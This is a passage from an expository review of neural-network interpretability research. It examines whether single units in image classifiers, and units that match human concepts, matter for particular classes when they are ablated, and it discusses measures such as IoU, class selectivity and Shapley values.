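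Chance is a bigger worry in their next experiment, which removed several units at once. For each class, they removed the conv5 unit whose loss reduced that class's accuracy the most, then the unit that did the most further damage, and so on. This is a greedy search, since it chooses each unit without considering later steps. Averaged over all the classes, removing five units lowered class accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Average class accuracy was about 50% before any units were removed, so at most roughly a fifth of it remained after removing ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

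Zhou and colleagues describe only one set of validation images, so they apparently used the same images to choose each unit to remove and to measure the damage. If each removal changed a new random 5% of outcomes, the worst of 256 units would appear to lower a class's accuracy by between 4 and 5 points at every step through luck alone, which could add up to about 20 points over five steps. The comparison with random units does not correct for this, because nobody selected those units for doing the most harm. Removing the same five units would probably lower a class's accuracy by less than 28 points on new images, though the drops for single units make it unlikely that the loss would disappear.

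### The ski resort experiment

Bau and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing units on one set of images and measuring the damage on another. They used the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that classified scenes from Places365. For the ski resort class, they removed each of the 512 units in turn and ranked them by how much balanced accuracy fell on training images. The top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on held-out images, 100 per class.

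If units rank high only because removing them happened to cause errors on a few training images, removing them would on average do no special harm on the held-out images. Any large loss on the held-out images must therefore come from something the units do for ski resorts in general.

The table gives the results, with one column added to make balanced accuracy easier to interpret.

| Units in the layer | Balanced accuracy, ski resorts | Ski resorts recognised if there are no false alarms | Accuracy over all classes |
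|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 63% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | 28% | – |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 7% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 55% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes correctly rejected. If the network rejects all the other scenes, then

share recognised = 2 × balanced accuracy − 100%

A classifier with 365 possible answers is very unlikely to label half of all scenes as ski resorts, so a balanced accuracy of 53.5% probably does not mean the network was guessing at random. If false alarms were near zero, the network without its top 20 units still recognised about 7% of ski resorts, compared with about 63% before. Any false alarms would make the true shares a little higher.

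The last row needs more caution because, with only 20 units left, the network misclassified almost every other kind of scene and may well have mistaken some of those scenes for ski resorts. If it mistook 10% of them, a balanced accuracy of 77.7% would mean that it recognised about 65% of ski resorts, slightly more than the intact network. The 20 units are enough to separate ski resorts from most other scenes, but not to classify scenes in general.

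The 20 units also matter to classes other than ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed them, accuracy over all classes fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 256 images out of 36,500. Ski resorts can account for only about 56 of these, so the other 200 or so must come from other classes, perhaps ones whose pictures also contain snow, mountains or trees. This fits Bau and colleagues' conclusion that each unit is important to a specific set of classes, and that different combinations of units support different classes.

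The ski resort result was typical. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 365 classes, removing the 20 units that mattered most to each class. This lowered balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, which corresponds to recognising about 6% of a class's images if there are no false alarms. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered balanced accuracy by only 3.6 points on average.

This result is the more secure of the two because of the held-out test, but it concerns groups of units. It shows that a class depends on a few units, about 4% of the layer, but not that it depends on any single one. The drops measured by Zhou and colleagues are still the main evidence for single units.

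Bau and colleagues also found support for these rankings without removing any units. They altered images imperceptibly to make the network give a wrong answer they had chosen. In one example, where the network mistook a ski resort for a bedroom, the alteration weakened the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units, and strengthened units for beds, people's heads and sofas in places where the image showed no such things. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose activation changed most were those the ablations had identified as most important to the original class and to the wrong answer.

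### Other ways of choosing the units

Ranking units by how much accuracy falls when each is removed alone can miss important ones. Suppose a network recognises 60% of the images of a class if it has either of two units, and none if it has neither. Removing just one unit does not lower this accuracy, so both appear unimportant. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. A unit's Shapley value is the accuracy it adds to a set of other units, averaged over all possible sets, with equal weight for each size of set. In the example, each unit adds 60 percentage points when the other is absent and nothing when it is present, so each has a value of 30.

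Ghorbani and Zou estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They calculated the values on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the other half. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average instead of at zero. For carousels, removing the ten filters with the highest values for that class cut accuracy to 20%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 40 filters caused similar declines for zebras, police vans and dumbbells, while overall accuracy did not fall much. One of the critical filters for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. A critical filter for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because people often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

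Before choosing filters for a class, Ghorbani and Zou set aside the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. This was sensible because some filters matter to almost every class. Removing the ten filters with the highest overall values reduced the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. A network can therefore lose most of its accuracy when very few units are removed, even if most of its units are dispensable. Many of the most valuable filters were in early layers, while filters specific to a class were more common in deeper ones.

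Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in ResNet-50 with another way of choosing units. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, they estimated how much each unit raised or lowered the network's highest class score on each image. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild data from a few components at a time, to find groups of units that tended to act together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they removed the leading units of the group most closely associated with it, or kept only those units.

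Removing 2% of a layer's units in this way greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units produced a network that could accurately classify black widows and nothing else. Grouping units by their effect on the output worked better than grouping them by their activations, which suggests that how strongly a unit responds to a class is an imperfect guide to how much the class depends on it. The removals became much more effective from the seventh block onwards, again indicating that class-specific units are in the later layers.

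Results are less consistent for transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. Melander and colleagues found that targeted removal worked less well in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks, but they suspect they did not adapt the method in the best way. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing selected groups of units from three transformer classifiers lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen units.

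Another safeguard against chance is to choose the units without looking at the damage that silencing them causes. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this with groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They chose the units by their responses to a separate set of pictures, then silenced each group and measured the change in accuracy on every ImageNet class. The losses from silencing different groups were broadly unrelated across classes, with an average correlation of 0.02. Different groups can therefore matter to different classes even when the units weren't chosen for the damage they cause.

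### Which class suffers

Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class that suffers most from losing a unit is not always the class that the unit prefers. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some idea of how often the two differ. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places365 from different random starting weights. They then trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three copies to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, given the unit's selectivity for every class. The classifier was correct for 38% of the conv5 units in the other two copies. Predictions based on concept alignment were about as accurate.

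That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but it is wrong for most units. Some errors are unavoidable, because when a unit's largest drop is only a few points, chance largely determines which class drops most. Others may arise because a class can activate a unit strongly without depending on it, if other units supply enough evidence. This might explain why removing the bed unit harmed the classification of youth hostels more than that of bedrooms. A picture of a bedroom may also show a wardrobe and bedside lamps, while a picture of a youth hostel may show little besides beds.

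Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how much these patterns vary between networks. They used a small network for handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, which classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. A single unit can matter to overall accuracy in a network this small. Removing one unit in the first hidden layer reduced overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with losses of more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Four of the 20 units in that layer hardly mattered.

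Another unit helped classify almost only the digit 1, and removing it reduced overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Meyes and colleagues say that this unit was easy to interpret but no more important overall than others, which agrees with the 2018 results of Morcos and colleagues.

Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. In each network, they removed the 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time and recorded the accuracy drop for every digit. For each digit, they calculated the standard deviation of its 20 drops. A large value means the digit depends much more on some units than on others. On average, the digits 1 and 4 depended on particular units more than the digit 2 did.

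This ranking did not hold in every network. Some networks relied on a few units to recognize a digit, while others with the same design and training images relied on their units more evenly. How much a class depends on single units therefore varies partly by chance between training runs. The 23-point loss for youth hostels, for example, comes from one trained copy of AlexNet, and another copy might distribute its evidence for beds across units differently.

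Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs, which often did more damage than the two separate removals added together. When they removed both the unit with the largest overall effect and the unit for the digit 1, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had classified correctly with either unit removed alone, so the two units were redundant for those sixes.

Removing units can also improve accuracy on a class. Removing one unit in the small network lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had led the network to misclassify a few fives in order to classify many more of the other digits correctly. They also found gains for some classes when they removed 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, a large network trained on ImageNet. The layers that mattered most differed from class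 to class.

### How training spreads a class over many units

If a class's dependence on single units varies between copies of a network, researchers should also be able to change it deliberately. Zhou and colleagues tested two common training techniques on AlexNet with Places365. They added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of one network. In another, they added dropout to conv5, randomly switching off half of that layer's units at each training step.

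With both techniques, ablating a single unit caused a smaller drop in accuracy for the class it affected most. The network with batch normalisation classified scenes about as accurately as the original while depending less on any one unit for a given class. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation makes units less selective and networks more resistant to ablation.

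Dropout had a much larger effect on conv5. It greatly lowered the max drops of all the units in the layer and left far fewer units that network dissection could match to a concept, while overall accuracy fell by 2 points. This fits Morcos and colleagues' suggestion that dropout leads a network to copy information across units. The max drops in conv4, the layer before, became larger. Zhou and colleagues regard this as compensation, so part of the specialisation seems to have moved to a layer without dropout.

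The original AlexNet had no such pressure, and its single units were more specialised towards particular classes than random combinations of units in the same layer. But dropout does not remove the dependence on small groups of units. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, to classify faces as male or female, one with dropout on its filters and one without. The version with dropout held up better when its most valuable filters were removed, but removing the top 30 of its 2,976 filters still destroyed its performance.

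## Whether units that match human concepts matter more

The bed and waterfall detectors that Zhou and colleagues singled out are easy to interpret, as are the snow, mountain, house and tree units that help a classifier recognize ski resorts. But these examples cannot show whether interpretable units matter more than the others in their layer. To test that, researchers have to score every unit for both interpretability and importance and compare the scores.

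In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. Zhou and colleagues had measured importance differently in 2018. In their network, removing a unit that matched a concept well lowered accuracy on the most affected class more than removing other units did, but lowered overall accuracy less. These results are compatible because a unit can matter to many classes and still have little effect on average accuracy across all classes. It is less clear that interpretability itself explains either result.

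### Counting the classes that depend on a unit

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of their VGG-16 layer for each of the 365 scene classes, as in the ski resort experiment, and treated the top four as important for that class. A unit's score is the number of classes for which it is among the top four. A snow unit in the top four for only ski resorts, ski slopes, glaciers and igloos would score 4.

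Every class has four places to fill, so the average score is fixed:

365 × 4 / 512 = 1,460 / 512 ≈ 2.9

If some units score high, others must score low, but chance also produces low scores. If the places went to units at random, about 113 of the 512 units would get one place or none, and probably no unit would get ten or more. A unit with a high score therefore very likely has a real role in several classes, while a score of 0 or 1 may be partly due to chance. Random errors in the rankings would tend to obscure a relationship with interpretability. They would create one only if they favoured units with high IoU.

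Bau and colleagues compared these scores with each unit's IoU for its best-matching concept and found that units that served more classes tended to have higher IoU. The main text of their article reports only the direction of this relationship, without a correlation coefficient or a measure of how widely the units scatter around the trend. If the relationship is strong, a researcher could use IoU to pick out units that many classes depend on, but if it is weak, many well-matched units could serve no class in particular.

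The score also counts only the classes in which a unit is among the four most important, not how much accuracy is lost when it is removed. A unit with the fifth-largest drop in 60 classes scores 0, even if removing it lowers accuracy in each class almost as much as removing the fourth-ranked unit. A unit can also rank fourth with a very small drop if the evidence for a class is spread evenly over many units.

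Bau and colleagues interpret the result to mean that object detectors split the hard problem of recognising a scene into simpler ones, such as finding snow or finding a bed, that are useful for many scenes. They also report that the units important to a class were mostly positively correlated with it. A unit therefore usually helps the network recognise a class by responding to something in pictures of that class, and less often by staying inactive and so ruling out other classes.

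Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives an example from a VGG-16 scene classifier. Unit 208 in the last convolutional layer responds to people wearing hats. Network dissection labelled it "person top", meaning the upper half of a person, because its list of parts includes the halves of each object. Removing the unit reduced accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, which have little in common apart from headgear. Bau suggests that the network may no longer detect baseball caps and construction helmets, but he calls such evidence circumstantial because nobody can ask a classifier what it perceives after a unit is removed.

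### Four properties and two kinds of damage

Zhou and colleagues compared the accuracy drops in their AlexNet, trained on Places365, with four properties of its units: class selectivity, concept alignment, the L1 norm of the unit's weights, and class correlation. Class correlation measures how closely a unit's activation x follows the probability p that the network gives to a class:

class correlation = E[(x − mean of x)(p − mean of p)] / (σ_x σ_p)

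Here E is the average over the images, and σ_x and σ_p are the standard deviations of x and p. Zhou and colleagues used the highest value over all the classes.

The signs of the correlations in their figure are easy to misread. They report a positive correlation between class selectivity and the overall accuracy drop, but explain that less selective units cause larger drops. They report a negative correlation with the max class accuracy drop, but explain that more selective units cause larger drops. Both explanations make sense only if they plotted each drop as a change in accuracy, so that a loss of 23 points counts as −23. A positive correlation then means that more selective units do less harm when ablated, and a negative one means that they do more. The table gives the results in words.

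| Units with higher values of | Harm to overall accuracy | Harm to the most affected class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | less | more |
| Class correlation | less | more |
| Concept alignment | less | more, but a weaker link |
| L1 norm | more | more |

Zhou and colleagues thought that concept alignment had the weaker correlation with the max drop because concept-aligned units spread their contribution over many classes. Their explanation anticipated the 2020 finding, but the correlation alone does not establish it. Gaps in the list of concepts would also weaken the correlation, because some units that clearly detect a missing concept would get low scores. The count of top-four places is better evidence because it directly measures how many classes a unit is important to.

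Layer depth could also explain the link between concept alignment and smaller overall drops, because the correlations pool all the layers and units in later layers tend to match more meaningful concepts. Depth could likewise confound the class selectivity results in the networks of Morcos and colleagues. The 2020 count avoids this problem because all 512 units belong to the same layer.

### How a unit can serve many classes and matter little overall

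A made-up example with 100 equally common classes shows how the two results can both hold. Removing unit A costs ten classes 5 points of accuracy each and gains the other 90 classes 0.3 points each. The overall accuracy drop is

(10 × 5 − 90 × 0.3) / 100 = (50 − 27) / 100 = 0.23 points

Removing unit B costs every class 0.6 points, so its overall drop is 0.6 points.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
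| Overall accuracy drop | 0.23 points | 0.6 points |
| Max class accuracy drop | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| Classes with the unit in the top four | up to 10 | possibly none |

Ablating unit B does more than twice as much harm overall as ablating unit A. But B is not in the top four for any class where four other units each cause a drop of more than 0.6 points when ablated, and this could be true of all 100 classes. Ablating A causes a 5-point drop in the ten classes it supports, which could easily put it in the top four for those classes. If concept-aligned units tend to resemble A and the rest tend to resemble B, concept alignment will be associated with smaller overall drops, larger maximum drops and more top-four places.

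The gains in the other 90 classes widen the gap between A and B. Even without them, ablating A would lower overall accuracy by 0.5 points, still less than ablating B does.

Suppose also that ablating a unit C lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points and affects no other class. Its max drop is six times that of A, and its overall drop is 0.3 points, but it ranks in the top four for only one class. A highly class-selective unit might behave like this, which would explain why selectivity predicted the max drop better than concept alignment did.

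The example shows that the findings are consistent, but not that real units behave this way. Zhou and colleagues used AlexNet and ordinary class accuracy, while Bau and colleagues used VGG-16 and balanced accuracy. A direct test of the explanation would be to calculate all three measures of damage for the same units and compare each with IoU.

### Predicting the class that suffers most

Zhou and colleagues also compared how well concept alignment and the other properties predict which class a unit matters to most. In their test on two held-out copies of AlexNet, the classifier making the predictions received each unit's full list of scores, such as its IoU with each of 1,198 concepts, not just the highest. It could therefore learn that units matching beds tend to matter to the youth hostel class.

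Predictions from concept alignment were correct for 38.67% of the units, those from class correlation for 38.28%, and those from class selectivity for 38.08%. Averaging the three sets of predicted probabilities gave 39.06%. The two test networks each have 256 conv5 units, so these percentages correspond to 198, 196, 195 and 200 correct predictions out of 512. Zhou and colleagues write that concept alignment outperforms the other two, but it was correct for only two more units than class correlation and three more than class selectivity. Chance alone gives each percentage a standard error of about 2 points, or 11 units.

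A fairer reading is that concept scores predict the most damaged class about as well as class scores do. This is still informative because most of the concepts are not classes the network was trained to recognize. However, the concepts also include some whole scenes, such as streets and pantries, which may have made the task easier.

The test is to predict which class removing a unit will hurt most. A classifier could do this correctly for every unit in a layer even if removing units that match human concepts well did the same damage as removing units that match them poorly, so the test does not show whether concept-aligned units matter more.

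### Interpretability and accuracy without ablation

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for a link between interpretability and accuracy in another way. They first extended network dissection to describe a unit with a combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single concepts, combines the best of them with others, keeps the ten combinations with the highest IoU, and repeats this until the formula reaches a chosen length.

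They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, ordinary network dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and a ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17.

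For each unit, Mu and Andreas then measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the scene classifier, this accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between units. The correlation grew as longer formulas described the units better.

They repeated the analysis on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly individual words and parts of speech in either sentence, along with how many words the sentences shared. The correlation was −0.60, so the network tended to be less accurate when the active unit was easier to describe.

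Mu and Andreas attribute this reversal to the kind of rule that such concepts can express. Unit 39 responds when the hypothesis contains "nobody", a word that often appears in contradictions. The rule is easy to state but unreliable. When they added "nobody but" to a hypothesis about ladies cooking, the network answered that it contradicted the premise, although the premise neither implied nor contradicted it. In the scene classifier, by contrast, the concepts were objects and other things that people had marked in pictures of scenes, and these concepts are mostly good evidence of what a scene is. They conclude that whether interpretable units are associated with high accuracy depends on the concepts in the list.

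These correlations do not measure a unit's importance, because Mu and Andreas did not remove any units to compute them. Suppose a network recognises 80% of bathrooms, and a unit fires only on bathrooms. The network's accuracy when the unit is active will be 80% even if the next layer gives the unit zero weight. The correlation of 0.31 could arise because recognisable objects appear more often in scenes that are easy to classify.

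Mu and Andreas edited some pictures to see whether the network's prediction would change. Turning the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, to suppress a unit that responds to water that is not blue, changed the prediction to "grotto". Pasting an igloo into a corridor, to activate a unit that responds to ice and igloos as well as clean rooms, changed the prediction to "clean room". These experiments show that the concepts influence the network's predictions, but editing a picture changes the activation of many units at once. Several other networks trained on the same scenes also misclassified the picture with blue water, so the effect did not depend on one particular unit in ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such explanations as causal proof.

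### Common concepts serve many scenes

Bau and colleagues used ablation to measure how many classes each unit serves, and found that this number correlates with the unit's IoU. Ablation shows that removing a unit harms certain classes, but the correlation does not show that removing it harms more classes because the unit matches a human concept.

An alternative explanation is that units matter to many classes because they detect widely shared features, many of which happen to have names. Trees, windows and people appear in many kinds of scene, so a unit that detects them can be useful to many classes. They are also the things that people name and label most often. A pattern that was equally common but had no name might be useful to just as many classes, but the unit detecting it would get a low IoU.

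The fixed activation threshold could strengthen the correlation further, because it limits the IoU for rare concepts as well as for very common ones. Suppose a concept appears in only one of the 365 scene classes and covers 20% of every picture in that class. It then covers about 0.055% of all the pixels. Even if the unit is active on every one of those pixels, its active area is 1% of the total, so its IoU cannot exceed

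0.055% / 1% ≈ 0.055

A concept that covers 20% of the pictures in ten classes occupies ten times as many pixels, so the ceiling is about 0.55. The ceiling reaches 1 at about 18 classes and falls for more widespread concepts.

A perfect detector of a concept found in only one scene class would therefore barely pass the usual cut-off of 0.04, and would fail it if the concept covered only 10% of each picture. Most units fall well short of a perfect score, so this ceiling will not matter much for concepts found in ten or twenty classes, but it is low enough to hold down the score for concepts found in only one. Units important to one class may seem less interpretable partly because the maximum possible score is lower for rare concepts.

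### Large weights and activations

Another possible explanation is that important units have a larger influence on the next layer. Removing a unit that usually outputs large numbers changes the next layer's input more than removing one whose outputs are near zero. The correlations reported by Zhou and colleagues give some support to this explanation, since the L1 norm of a unit's weights was the only property that correlated with more harm both overall and in the most affected class. Units with large weights tend to have large activations, other things being equal.

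Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested how activation size combines with class selectivity. They used AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For a chosen class, they gave every unit in a layer two scores:

1. Selectivity is the difference between the unit's average activation for the chosen class and its average activation for other classes.
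2. Magnitude is the unit's average activation over all the images.

They divided the units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four groups by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They then removed one group at a time and measured the damage as the number of ranks the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. A fall from first place to eleventh, for example, was ten ranks of damage.

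In all four networks, removing the group with the highest selectivity and the highest magnitude did the most damage, generally far more than removing neighbouring groups, including those that were just as selective but less active. In AlexNet, removing this group from the third convolutional layer lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 ranks, while the damage for juncos, a kind of bird, did not exceed 60 ranks in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the remaining two networks, other groups also mattered, and in MobileNetV2 highly active groups were consistently important.

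Hayne and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the 2018 studies found only weak relationships between selectivity and damage. An average over all selective units mixes a few very active ones, which matter a great deal, with many quieter ones that matter little. But Hayne and colleagues' measure of selectivity, unlike the index used by Morcos and colleagues, depends on activation size, so it does not fully separate selectivity from magnitude.

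They also did not measure concept alignment, so their experiment shows only that activation size is a plausible explanation for the 2020 result. Larger activations could not raise IoU directly, because network dissection sets a separate threshold for each unit. If every activation of a unit doubled, its threshold would double too, and the IoU would stay the same. Any link would have to come from training, during which a unit that the network uses heavily might develop both strong activations and clear selectivity for one concept.

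Activation size alone would also be an imperfect control. In a network that turns negative sums into zero, a researcher could double a unit's activations and halve the weights the next layer applies to them without changing the network's output. Removing the unit would do the same damage as before. A better control would combine the unit's activations with those weights to measure how much the unit contributes to the next layer.

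### Which controls researchers have run

Zhou and colleagues included a random number as a fifth property of each unit, to show what a meaningless correlation looks like in their data. They also found that single units were more specialised towards particular classes than random combinations of units were. Bau's thesis describes a similar result for interpretability. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the original units matched 72 different concepts with an IoU above 0.04. After a random rotation, which mixes the units without losing information, the new directions matched only 18.

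Mixing the units therefore reduces both concept matching and the damage that ablation does to individual classes. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout on conv5 did the same. This is further evidence that the two properties are correlated, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, because both procedures also change how activation is distributed among the units.

The main text of the 2020 article reports no control for how common a concept is or for activation size. A suitable test would compare units that differ in IoU but contribute about equally to the next layer and respond to about the same number of classes. If the units with higher IoU still mattered for more classes, concept matching would improve the prediction. Otherwise, IoU would only be a proxy for how widely the network uses a feature.

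### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers test parts of this relationship, though none described here repeats the 2020 count. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) examined networks used to estimate a treatment's effect. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts one quantity from a layer's activations, to recover a variable called W1. Removing the 10% of neurons that the probe weighted most heavily affected the estimate considerably more than removing random neurons or those with the least weight.

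This supports the view that units matter more when they match something people can name. It is weak evidence for image classifiers, however, because it concerns one variable in a biostatistics model, and neurons chosen for carrying that variable are not necessarily easy to interpret individually.

*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose and refine descriptions of units in image networks. To check the descriptions, the researchers used an image generator to remove the named concept from pictures. Removing volcanoes reduced the activation of one ResNet-50 unit almost to zero, and removing steam trains did the same to another. This is stronger evidence for a label than overlap alone because it shows that the unit's response depends on the concept, but it does not test whether the network's predictions for any class depend on the unit.

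A result from a language model seems to be evidence against the importance of units that match human concepts. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), the researchers switched off a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from words that carry content. This changed the network's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which is negligible on the scale of a language model's loss. They think the change was so small because training had spread the same feature over many units.

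If concept-aligned units in image classifiers have more duplicates than other units, single ablations will understate their importance, and the true relationship between concept alignment and importance could be stronger than Bau and colleagues found. Duplicate labels are common. When Mu and Andreas gave each unit of their scene classifier a single concept, each concept they used labeled 2.61 units on average, and only 42% of the concepts appeared just once. But when they used formulas of up to three concepts, 97% of the descriptions were unique. Two units that share the label "bed" may therefore respond to different things, and one may be unable to replace the other.

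## How the measure of interpretability shapes the comparison

Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes match human concepts better, measuring interpretability by each unit's overlap (IoU) with its best-matching concept. A unit can score low because nobody could make sense of it, but also because its concept is very common, very rare or missing from the list, or because the masks marking the concept are wrong. If such errors are frequent, many unlabelled units are interpretable, and the comparison is weaker evidence about interpretability than it seems.

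### The ceiling on overlap

In the 2020 version of network dissection, the activation threshold makes every unit active on 1% of positions. Suppose a concept covers a share q of all positions. The area where the unit is active and the concept is present cannot exceed the smaller of the two areas. The area that the unit and the concept cover between them cannot be less than the larger one. IoU is the first divided by the second, so

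IoU ≤ min(q, 0.01) / max(q, 0.01)

If a concept covers a fraction q of all positions, the ceiling is 0.01 / q when q is above 1% and q / 0.01 when q is below 1%. The ceiling is therefore below the usual cut-off of 0.04 when q is more than 25% or less than 0.04%. For example, if wall clocks appear in one picture out of 30 and fill 1% of each of those pictures, they cover about 0.03% of all positions, so even a unit that responded to every wall clock would not get the label "wall clock".

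Concepts between these limits can pass, but the cut-off is much stricter for some than for others. Let p be the share of the unit's active area that lies on the concept. The intersection is then 0.01p and the union is 0.01 + q − 0.01p, so an IoU of at least 0.04 requires

p ≥ 0.04 × (0.01 + q) / (1.04 × 0.01)

| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active area that must lie on the concept | Same share if the unit fires at random |
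|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 81% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 42% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 4.0% | 0.05% |

The figures in the last two rows are stricter than they look, because a concept that covers only 0.05% of positions can fill at most 5% of the active area. To reach the 4% cut-off, the unit has to cover about 81% of the concept. The cut-off is most lenient for concepts that cover about 1% of positions. A unit can be labelled with such a concept even if 92% of its active area lies outside it, while a much more accurate detector of a very common or very rare concept stays unlabelled.

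### Inaccurate masks and missing concepts

The 2020 masks came from a segmentation network with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. A unit active on exactly the true area of a typical object would therefore have an IoU of only about 23% with the network's mask. These figures are averages over many concepts, and the network probably outlines common objects better than rare ones, which would give units that detect common objects a further advantage. Mask errors can also raise a unit's score, for instance if a snow unit is also active on white walls that the network mislabels as snow.

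The 2020 list had 1,825 concepts. Most were parts of objects, and the rest were objects, materials and colours. Unlike the 2017 list, it had no general textures such as stripes. Neither list included edge orientation, which is among the easiest properties of a unit to understand.

This gap matters because Ukita's 2018 ablation study, *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, which Leavitt and Morcos cite, found that orientation-selective units were the more important ones. Network dissection would leave such a unit unlabelled, or name it after an object whose edges run at the angle the unit detects. Anyone who then counted the unit as uninterpretable would underestimate how much interpretable units matter. The effect on the 2020 result is probably small, because Bau and colleagues compared units in the last convolutional layer, and edge detectors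 mostly appear in early layers. It could be larger in studies that pool units from all layers, such as Zhou and colleagues'.

The importance of a simple feature also depends on how the network learned, so it can differ between networks of the same kind. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) compares standard ImageNet networks with networks whose training imitates the development of vision. The researchers ablated first-layer units in order of their sensitivity to colour or to fine detail. The harm from removing the least sensitive units, relative to the harm from removing the most sensitive ones, was greater in the networks with developmental training than in the standard networks.

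### When measures disagree about a unit

Class selectivity has its own problems as a measure of interpretability. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on the same units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using only the 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly.

Gale and colleagues tested 2,239 units in fc7, the last hidden layer. Of these, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, but only 14 scored above 0.9 on another common measure, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. Gale and colleagues also counted how many images of a class activated a unit more than any image of another class did. For the best unit, this was only 8% of the images in its class.

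Unit 1199 in fc6, the layer before, responds to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, and its class selectivity is 0.92. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and another 72 monarch images do not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, as measured by informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The unit's informedness was 0.82, but they report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold did not show monarchs. They concluded that the unit is not a butterfly detector.

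This judgement is harsher than the one Bau and colleagues made of their airplane unit, which was 85.6% accurate when both groups of images counted equally. On the same scale, the butterfly unit scores (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 91%. The judgements differ mainly because only about one in 580 images shows a monarch. If a unit wrongly identified 1% of the other images as monarchs, it would produce about 7,200 false alarms and at most 1,241 correct detections. Similarly, if the airplane unit makes errors equally often on airplanes and other images, about 99% of the ImageNet images above its cut-off don't show airplanes.

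A unit can be useful without being a good detector, because later layers combine it with many others. Gale and colleagues accept Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing a selective unit tends to hurt the corresponding class most. They think such a unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in that class than elsewhere. If so, ablation can correctly identify which class depends on the unit even if the unit's label is wrong.

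They also generated 100 images that strongly activated each unit and asked at least five volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of output units but for only 4.3% of units in conv5, or about 11 of 256. By contrast, Bau's thesis reports that units in this layer of an AlexNet matched 72 different concepts. The volunteers' task was narrower, because they had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Generated images can also be hard to interpret. But when the volunteers agreed on an object for a conv5 unit, it never matched the unit's class under the selectivity index. For unit 183, they saw dogs, while the class under the index was monitors.

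An experimenter who sorted units by class selectivity, IoU or human judgement would therefore put many of them in different groups before ablating anything.

### Checking the measures themselves

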